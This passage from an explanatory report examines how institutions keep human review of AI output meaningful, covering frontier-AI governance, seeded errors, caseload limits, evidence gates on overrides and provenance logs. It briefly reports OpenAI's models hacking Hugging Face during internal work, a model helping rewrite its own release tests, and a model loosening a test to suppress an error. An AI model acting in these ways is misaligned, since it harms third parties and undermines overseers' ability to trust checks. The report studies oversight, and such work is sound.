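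METR also reviewed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a review can establish what went wrong and inform later decisions, but it comes too late to protect the people already affected.

### Rules about training and release

The Hugging Face incident also shows why checks just before release may come too late. OpenAI's models did the damage during the company's own work, and OpenAI later paused some training, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers released models but only some internal uses.

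In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. An earlier checkpoint would be an improvement, but the developer would still write the safety case, possibly with much help from its own model. The value of the safety case would depend on whether anyone outside the company could reject it. A reviewer given a thousand polished pages and a deadline might be no better placed than the caseworker.

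Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers from 2028. Auditors paid to find faults could examine how a company reached its conclusions. The late start is a weakness. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so by 2028 the process being audited may be very different from the one legislators had in mind. The White House accord, which leading developers signed in September 2026, applies sooner but is voluntary.

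| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who sees it | Who can stop training or a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's process for Opus 4.6 | Its own teams, with Claude's help, and some outside testers | Internal reviewers and executives; the public sees the system card | Anthropic's executives |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, with outsiders checking | The evaluators and whoever they may report to | The developer |
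| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR, using Anthropic's data and interviews | METR; the public sees what Anthropic did not redact | Anthropic |
| METR's Hugging Face review | METR, after the incident | METR and readers of its review | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | The developer | Whoever reviews the case | The reviewer, if the rule lets it refuse |
| Audits under SB 315 | The developer, with auditors checking | The auditors and whoever receives their findings | An audit alone stops nothing |
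| White House accord | The developer | Whoever the developer agrees to show | The developer |

Most of these arrangements let more people see or test the evidence but leave the decision with the company that benefits from it. Executives may still hesitate to release a model if they know an outsider will publish a critical report. But that depends on their concern for the company's reputation, and they may also feel pressure to release because competitors are about to.

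### The case for delegating more

There is also a serious argument for giving AI a larger part in governance. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, starts from the observation that legislatures already delegate power to agencies that know more than the legislatures do and may not share their aims. Administrative law has developed ways to control such agencies that don't require matching their expertise, and Caputo draws five lessons for AI from it.

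Overseers can balance capability against control, since an agency is useless if it needs permission for everything and dangerous if it sets its own goals. Delegation should also have a limited purpose. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might reserve some matters for themselves, such as critical risk thresholds, or at least closely supervise any AI that works on them.

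Procedure can partly make up for an overseer's lack of expertise. A judge who knows little chemistry can still check whether an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than reasons invented afterwards. Caputo also wants affected people to have a say, because they know things the experts do not and their participation makes a decision more legitimate. Finally, he says it is often sensible to rely on someone more competent.

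He applies these lessons to a developer that must set thresholds for when a model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. An AI could do the research and propose a threshold under clear instructions, but an accountable person might still need to accept or reject it. An AI could also decide how to divide a limited number of human testers among different risks, if it explained its choices and a person approved any very large change. It might do this better than staff who have fixed ideas about where the dangers are.

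Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the comparison has gaps. Courts can control agencies because the courts are independent and can overturn decisions, but an AI company's reviewers work for the same employer as its executives. A requirement to give reasons is also harder to enforce on a model. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions about job applicants were often inconsistent with the reasons the models gave. Caputo hopes that research on models' internal workings will eventually provide better evidence of their reasons than anyone can get from a human official.

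American courts used to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of the statutes that defined the agencies' powers. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 because, in Caputo's account, deference gave agencies too much autonomy. A model that helps rewrite the tests for its own release has similar influence over its own limits.

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour that would avoid some of this. People would choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents would search for methods that score well, and people would refine the results. The agents could then do a great deal of work without deciding what counts as success. The people who choose the benchmarks would still need enough time to understand them, and enough independence from the release schedule to say that a model had failed.

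## Organisational controls proposed to keep the reviewer's authority real

Reviewers need time to understand the evidence and enough independence to reject it, whether they are caseworkers, detectives, insurance doctors or staff inside an AI company. Researchers and regulators have proposed many controls to protect both, but have tested few. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that draw on public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible use. The only directly relevant evidence it identifies is a small test (n = 10) in which experts accepted deceptive cyber-threat reports as often as authentic ones.

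### Protecting the reviewer's own judgement

A reviewer who reads the AI output first may never form her own opinion, so an office can hide the output until she has recorded a provisional decision. In the invented benefits office, the caseworker would read the warehouse worker's file, enter "grant", "refuse" or "unsure", and only then see the finding about the March wages. This order has improved decisions in some experiments. The office can also see how often she abandons her own view for the AI's and, where someone later establishes the facts, whether she was right to switch.

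The main drawback is time. The office has 840 minutes of reading time a day for 200 files, and a proper reading takes 42 minutes. Requiring a provisional decision on just ten randomly chosen files would use half of that time and leave about two minutes for each of the other 190. A caseworker in a hurry could also defeat the control by guessing or by entering "unsure" every time. And people can't do some tasks unaided, since no detective can look through 49 million photographs before running a face search.

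A cheaper control is to show the reviewer what the AI found without telling her what it would decide. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a large research meeting, did this for its 2026 edition. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, using tools to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. The final review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. At least two people also reviewed each paper, and senior committee members made the decisions with access to all the reviews. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each.

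In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Nearly half (46.6%) thought it had found problems that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Authors and committee members together rated the AI reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also as more likely to contain technical errors and exaggerate minor issues.

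These answers suggest that the committee kept its authority and gained some useful evidence, but they can't establish this because people may not notice when a review has swayed them. The conference gave every paper an AI review, so nobody can compare its decisions with decisions made without one. None of the AI reviews included a score, so the pilot can't show whether leaving the score out mattered. The pilot also replaced no human reviewers. The conference recruited more than 28,000 committee members and used AI to give them better evidence, so an office that bought AI to cut its staff would be trying something quite different.

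Withholding the recommendation is easy to get around. A review that lists nine weaknesses and one strength amounts to a recommendation to reject. A reviewer who wants a verdict can also paste the paper into a chatbot and ask for one. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes how another conference, ICML, barred AI from one of its reviewing tracks. ICML used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the ban, then rejected hundreds of submissions connected with the suspect reviews.

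A third control is to require officials to give a reason whether they accept or reject a tool's recommendation. The Home Office's immigration tool required one only for rejections, which made accepting quicker. In the benefits office, writing the extra reasons would leave less time for reading files. At one minute per reason, a caseworker with 100 files would spend 100 of her 420 minutes writing. The office could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of her decisions, after she had made them, so that she would have to treat every file as one she might need to explain.

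The evidence for requiring equal paperwork for acceptances and rejections is indirect. Research has found that people who expect to justify a decision tend to examine it more thoroughly, but it did not test this rule. Using standard phrases or copying the AI's own explanation would defeat the rule. It would be better to require the page number of an original document that supports the decision, which a supervisor can look up. Ye suggests "judgment ownership checkpoints", points at which a named person must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it, answer a challenge and take responsibility for correcting it. A supervisor would learn more by telephoning the caseworker about one of yesterday's files than by reading a paragraph in the record. Ye's position paper is built on two illustrative cases, so it does not measure how well the checkpoints would work.

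### Measuring what reviewers catch

A manager can use seeded errors to measure what share of errors her reviewers catch, which an override rate doesn't measure, as its formula showed. The best-known precedent is threat image projection, which airports use to test X-ray screeners. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener stops the bag or lets it through, the software shows her that the threat was artificial and records whether she caught it.

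The benefits office could take closed claims whose facts it has established, put a false finding into some of the AI summaries, and slip the files into the caseworkers' queues. It would also need to include some correct summaries, because a caseworker who rejected every summary would otherwise get a perfect score. It would have to recall each test file before a letter went out.

Small samples make reviewers' catch rates seriously unreliable. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 seeded errors scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from about 67% to 89%. A colleague who catches 45 has an interval of about 79% to 96%. The intervals overlap, and a gap of five errors could easily be luck. If ten reviewers all had a true catch rate of 80%, the luckiest would typically catch about 44 of 50 and the unluckiest about 36. A manager who ranked them would be praising one and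 disciplining the other for a difference due to chance.

Measuring one reviewer's catch rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 seeded errors. A reviewer who checks 100 files a day, one of them with a seeded error, would need more than a working year to see that many. Measuring the office as a whole is much easier. If ten reviewers together catch 400 of 500 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the office's catch rate is about 76% to 83%, which is precise enough to decide whether review is working.

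The seeded errors also have to be as hard to spot as the system's real mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested people on false matches from four commercial algorithms. Even untrained reviewers caught some of them, which is a point in favour of human review. But when an algorithm used stricter settings, it made fewer errors, and people found the remaining ones harder to detect. The rate at which reviewers accepted false matches also varied nearly twofold between the algorithms.

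An office that upgrades its AI system and keeps its old seeds will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It could collect new seeds from the upgraded system's known mistakes, but those include only the mistakes somebody noticed. Managers under pressure may also prefer easy seeds, since a high score reflects well on them. Someone outside the reviewing team should choose the seeds, and the office should decide beforehand the catch rate at which it would stop using the system.

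### Fitting the caseload to the time available

A caseload limit is based on how long a proper review takes. At 42 minutes a file, the benefits office can decide 20 files a day. If the AI summary gives accurate page references and cuts the review to 21 minutes, the limit rises to 40. That doubles the office's output, whereas letting the software set the pace would increase it tenfold.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, explains why organisations resist this arithmetic. The people best able to check AI output are often the skilled staff whose workload the organisation bought AI to reduce. Managers plan around the AI's speed and end up with a backlog of checking. Bara adds that oversight becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, because reviewers find fewer mistakes, even though the remaining ones can do more damage. Bara has not yet tested the framework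 in the field.

Pathologists in the experiment described earlier relied on AI more under time pressure, so there is good reason to expect that giving reviewers more time would help. However, the experiment did not test a caseload limit, and a limit is easy to evade. A manager can count three claims from one household as one file, and a caseworker can leave a file open on her screen while she does something else. Average review times can also hide rushed reviews, because two hours on one claim can offset ten seconds on each of many others. Any limit should come with a record of which documents the reviewer opened.

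Stanford Law School's essay on accountability elasticity suggests finding weak points before volume grows by asking which accountability mechanisms would increase if use of the system increased a hundredfold. This includes asking who would review the additional decisions, who could stop the system, and who would investigate a failure and answer to the person affected. For the benefits office, the test would be to imagine 2,000 files a day instead of 20, with the same two caseworkers.

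| Check | At 2,000 files a day |
|---|---|
| Automatic log | Grows with the volume at little cost |
| Full review of each file | The two caseworkers can cover 1% of the files |
| Audit of 300 random files | Estimates the overall error rate about as precisely as before |
| Appeals | If the same share of people appeal, the office needs a hundred times the appeal staff |
| Power to stop the system | One manager can still use it, but many more wrong letters go out first |

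The audit barely has to grow as the number of decisions rises, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of files in the sample. But if the system makes 2,000 decisions a day and 5% are wrong, that is 100 wrong decisions a day, and even an audit that measures the error rate perfectly helps only the few people whose files it samples. An office can therefore keep good statistics at any volume and still have no way to correct most individual mistakes.

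Many organisations try to save time by sending people only the outputs that the AI marks as uncertain. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows that the number sent can depend heavily on how the task is set up. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy against human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but with the same cut-off for the confidence score, the share of outputs flagged for a person to check ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. An office handling 200 files a day would send about two to a reviewer at the low end and 82 at the high end. An office that wanted to look as if it needed few reviewers could therefore choose a set-up that flagged few files. The scores were not calibrated probabilities of being right, and Yorke did not test what reviewers would have done with the flagged outputs.

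### Separating the people and the checks

West Midlands Police let the commander who had argued for the football ban assemble the evidence for it. An institution can prevent this by having different people produce the evidence, verify it and make the decision, as the benefits office did while it had its records unit. This adds a salary and slows the decision, but it means someone with no stake in the answer checks the evidence, for example by telephoning the employer in a benefits case.

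It is less clear whether the separation needs its own department. In 1983 the Red Book committee found no clear evidence that it did. American bank regulators similarly advised in April 2026 that the quality of a check depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on organisational structure. A verifier who reads only the AI summary, or who needs the producer's manager to approve her promotion, is not independent in practice, even if she works in a separate unit.

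People in separate roles also need separate sources of evidence. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations agreed on the topic of about 900 questions, but the human coders chose a different topic for 191 of those (21%). If an office treated unanimous agreement as verification, about one in five of the labels it approved would be doubtful. Using models from different companies may help less than it seems to, because researchers who compared more than 350 language models found that the models' errors were substantially correlated even across providers.

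*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes checks that do not depend on a model's judgement. An AI system wrote a program that generated the shape of an aircraft wing spar. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before anyone could use it, and it passed them all at the first attempt. Ordinary engineering software then calculated the stresses, which looked acceptable. But Tan had decided before the run to also require evidence that the result settled as the simulation divided the spar into smaller pieces. That evidence was insufficient, so the question went to an engineer to decide.

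Tan ran this demonstration himself on one component, and he does not claim that it proves the part safe. It is valuable because the standard was set before anyone saw an answer, so nobody could relax it to accept an attractive one. The AI system also took no part in writing the tests, unlike the hurried engineer's model, which loosens a test to remove an error message.

A fixed check can still test for the wrong thing. In the benefits office, checking whether the employer paid the man in March would confirm the false finding every time, whereas checking the dates he worked would reveal the error. Software can apply either rule perfectly, so someone who understands the allowance has to choose between them.

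*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other regulators, describes "effective challenge" in banks as critical analysis by objective experts who can also bring about changes. These reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to remain objective, and the standing and influence to get the model changed. The clerk in the records unit has the expertise and independence to check wage records, but she lacks the standing and influence if the office can ignore her telephone call. Under the guidance, banks should also validate products they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code. Many employers do less to check their hiring software.

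This idea is demanding, but the document that contains it is rather weak. It replaced guidance from 2011 and states that it sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple rule-based software, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore gives no direct instructions to a bank that adopts a language model to summarise loan files. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information about such models.

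A bank can also easily imitate effective challenge by appointing a distinguished expert, filing her reports and changing nothing. A regulator could check whether the challenge is effective by counting the models the bank has altered, restricted or withdrawn because of it, and a count of zero over several years would suggest that it isn't.

Provenance records, which show where each claim came from, make these controls easier to apply. If the Birmingham group's papers had marked one sentence as the product of a Copilot search, someone could have checked that sentence first. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what different kinds of record can prove. A hash, a digital fingerprint of a file, can show that nobody has altered the file since the hash was made, but not that its contents were true. A signature can link an approval to a particular key or identity, and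 a log can show that the approval took place, but neither shows that the person understood what they were approving.

Brömme also offers a simple measure of whether the log is complete:

C = M ÷ N

N is the number of events the log should contain, and M is the number of those events it does contain. If the benefits office decided 200 claims and the log holds 190 approvals or refusals, C is 95%. The office must get N from a source other than the log, such as the number of letters it posted. If it counts the log's entries to get N, missing entries are left out of both numbers and C is always 100%. Brömme's model is conceptual, and he has not tested it on a working system.

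Provenance records also depend on people being willing to be honest about using AI. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness or poor editorial work. Staff are more likely to disclose their use of AI if they aren't automatically punished for it, although an institution still has to punish some uses.

### When a reviewer should need evidence to overrule

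Reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct output, but the controls described so far are based on the assumption that a stronger reviewer makes better decisions. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a rule that limits these errors. The reviewers in the experiment were language models, so it provides no direct evidence about people.

One AI agent proposed one of seven policy options, and a second agent reviewed the proposal. Each of the 96 tasks involved seven invented people with different preferences. The first agent had to rule out any policy unacceptable to one protected person, then choose the remaining option closest to everybody's wishes overall. Ali gave the reviewer three kinds of proposal for each task: a correct one, one that broke the rule about the protected person, and one that obeyed the rule but was not the best option available.

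He then applied two policies to the same review. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation took effect whenever the software could read it. Under the evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer had correctly documented that the proposal broke the rule and that the replacement did not. A program checked the documentation against the task data. Ali ran the experiment with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and repeated it with another 96 tasks about choosing public projects within a budget. The table shows how many percentage points the share of exactly right final choices changed when the gate replaced broad override.

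| Task and reviewer | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke the rule | Proposal obeyed the rule but was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy choice, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy choice, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Public projects, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Public projects, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, each model with broad authority replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate prevented all of this damage with very little downside. On the public projects, it also blocked many good improvements, because the reviewer has no violation to document when a proposal is acceptable but not the best.

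The direction of these effects follows from the rules themselves, as Ali acknowledges. The useful result is their size, which allows an institution to work out when a gate would pay. Take the Qwen reviewer on the public projects, and suppose that no proposals break the rule. If a share p of them are correct, the gate gives more right answers when

59.4 × p > 51.0 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 46%. For Mistral on the same tasks, the figure is 68%. On the policy tasks, it is below 7% for both.

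The original format always asked for a recommendation, which may have pushed the reviewers to replace proposals. Ali therefore reran 48 of the policy tasks with an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a wrong one. Neither model escalated any case. An option to escalate may be worth having, but these results are a reason not to count it as a safeguard until reviewers have been seen to use it.

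Larger models might review much better, and so might people. The tasks also had answers that a program could calculate, which few benefits claims do. In an office that already has too few overrides, a gate on them would make it even harder to reject the AI finding, as the immigration tool does. The benefits office would do better to gate refusals instead, so that none took effect until the record contained a document that independently confirmed the finding. Detroit's corroboration rule for face matches works similarly. Staff can satisfy such a rule with weak documents, so the office would have to specify which ones count.

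### Making the institution prove its case

An individual reviewer can't fix a system that the agency should never have adopted. Green therefore wants to move the main burden from the person who reviews each output to the agency that adopts the system. In the first stage of his proposal, the agency writes a justification for using the algorithm in high-stakes decisions. It must show that an algorithm suits the decision, that experiments support its planned human oversight, and that the algorithm improves the decisions people make. If it lacks that evidence, it may not use the system, even if it adds a reviewer. In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification and waits for democratic review and approval.

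For the benefits office, this could mean a trial on old claims, with some caseworkers seeing the AI summaries and others working without them. The trial would delay the purchase and take staff time. It might also show that the summaries help nobody, and finding that out before signing a contract would save the office money.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, illustrate why a trial matters with two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI system and both report 94% accuracy. One randomised the system's introduction, so that it can compare results with its previous standard of care, and recorded each time a clinician disagreed with the system. The other let doctors use it when they liked and kept only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to keep the system, although the system may be working equally well in both. Srivastava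 and Sah also argue that an organisation should set the standard of proof before looking at the evidence, and renew the evidence as conditions change.

That last requirement would close the easiest loophole in Green's scheme. Without it, an agency could test its caseworkers with 42 minutes per file, win approval, and then give them four minutes. Approval should lapse when the caseload rises or the developer replaces the model. The public has little time to read technical reports, so the second stage could also become a formality. Someone with the expertise to criticise the trial would have to take part, as outside evaluators are meant to do at AI developers. Green's case against untested oversight is well supported, but his alternative is still a proposal, and its success would depend on who did the reviewing.

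Even a well-tested system will make mistakes about particular people, and those people need a way to challenge its findings. The Stanford essay argues that an institution provides only as much accountability as the affected person can use. With a useful right of appeal, the warehouse worker would learn which finding led to the refusal, see the bank record behind it, and have access to somebody who can reverse the decision. The office should also keep paying his allowance until that person has decided. Otherwise, he could lose his flat while waiting, and the office would save money by delaying.

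Since few people appeal, the office should treat each successful appeal as a sign of similar errors in other claims. Suppose the system has misread late holiday pay in 500 claims and 0.2% of those claimants appeal, the rate that federal data suggested for American health insurance denials. The office would receive one appeal. Correcting only that claim would leave 499 people without their money, whereas searching for every refusal that rested on a late payment could help them all. An office that wanted to avoid this search could settle a strong appeal quickly and record no reason, so the rules should require it to record the cause of each reversal.

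### The case for automating openly

Some decisions might be better with no reviewer at all. If an insurer's doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a claim, their signatures don't make the decision more accurate, and they help hide who made it. An institution that admitted the software had decided would have to answer for the decision directly, and no doctor or caseworker would take the blame. It could use the saved time for audits and appeals. Tan similarly argues that putting a person around every AI contribution is cautious but a poor general principle, since a repeatable check or a statistical test sometimes works better. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also suggests that adding people tends to lower performance when the AI is more accurate than they are.

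The benefits office could put this into practice with its existing staff. Instead of spreading 840 minutes over 200 files, the two caseworkers could audit ten random decisions a day for 42 minutes each and give the same attention to ten appeals. After 30 working days they would have audited 300 decisions. If they found no errors, they could use a rule of thumb that Tan mentions, in which the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about

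3 ÷ 300 = 1%

That is far more than the office learns from four-minute reviews. But the system could fail everyone in a small group without changing the average much. Suppose one claimant in 200 has late holiday pay and the system wrongly refuses every one of them. A random sample of 300 files would have a 22% chance of including none of these claims. In the same 30 days, the office would have wrongly refused about 30 people their allowance.

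Green rejects full automation as the answer to weak oversight because a fixed set of rules can't respond to an individual's circumstances. His objection is strongest for decisions like this one, where a man can lose his home through a mistake before an appeal succeeds. It is weaker for decisions such as a small refund, where someone can easily check the facts and reverse the outcome without lasting harm.

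Automating only the favourable decisions avoids much of the conflict. Suppose the system can approve 140 of the day's 200 claims, and caseworkers decide the other 60. They would have 14 minutes for each claim that might be refused, more than three times what they have now. Medicare's WISeR pilot similarly reserves refusals for clinicians. The office would have to audit the approvals for fraud, and applicants would learn what gets a claim approved. The office would also need to monitor which claims went to caseworkers, because a group that always had to wait for one would be at a disadvantage even if the caseworkers treated it fairly.

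A more flexible alternative is to let the AI system's influence rise and fall with its tested reliability. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, writes the final action as a weighted average:

action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If the AI suggests putting 60% of a fund into shares, an established method suggests 40%, and the AI's suggestion has a weight (α) of 0.25, the fund puts in 45%. The organisation raises α as evidence of reliability accumulates and lowers it when the evidence weakens. It does not treat the AI's stated confidence as proof. In Dixon's simulations, this approach did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the established method did better when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon also tested the policy on historical market data, but not in a workplace. An office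 can't partly refuse an allowance, but it could vary the share of files that get a full human reading in the same way.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view before seeing the AI's | The reviewer never forms an independent opinion | Moderate: some experiments found better decisions |
| Withholding the AI's recommendation | The reviewer adopts the AI's verdict | Weak: a very large pilot, but with survey answers and no comparison group |
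| Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Rejection takes more work than acceptance | Weak: indirect support from research on accountability |
| Seeded errors | The institution does not know what reviewers miss | Good for measuring a whole office if the seeds are realistic; poor for ranking individuals on small samples |
| Caseload limits | Reviewers have too little time | Moderate evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI; no direct test of a limit |
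| Separate producers, verifiers and adjudicators | The person assembling the evidence wants a particular result | Mixed: the rigour of the check may matter more than the structure |
| Checks the producing system did not write | The producer and the checker share mistakes | Good for facts that a fixed rule can test; weak for matters of judgement |
| Effective challenge | Verifiers lack the power to change anything | Uncertain: banks have long used it, but the current guidance reports no measured effect |
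| Provenance records | Nobody knows where a claim came from | Good for showing origin and later alteration; none for truth |
| An evidence gate on overrides | Reviewers spoil correct output | Weak for people: one experiment, with language models as reviewers |
| Justification and approval before use | An agency relies on oversight that does not work | Strong evidence of the problem; the remedy is untested |
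| Appeal rights | People cannot get their own cases corrected | Moderate: appeals do reverse decisions, but few people use them |
| Full automation with audit and appeal | Nominal review hides who decided | Moderate where the AI outperforms people and mistakes are reversible; weak elsewhere |
| Authority that varies with tested reliability | A fixed boundary no longer suits the system | Weak: simulations and replayed market data only |
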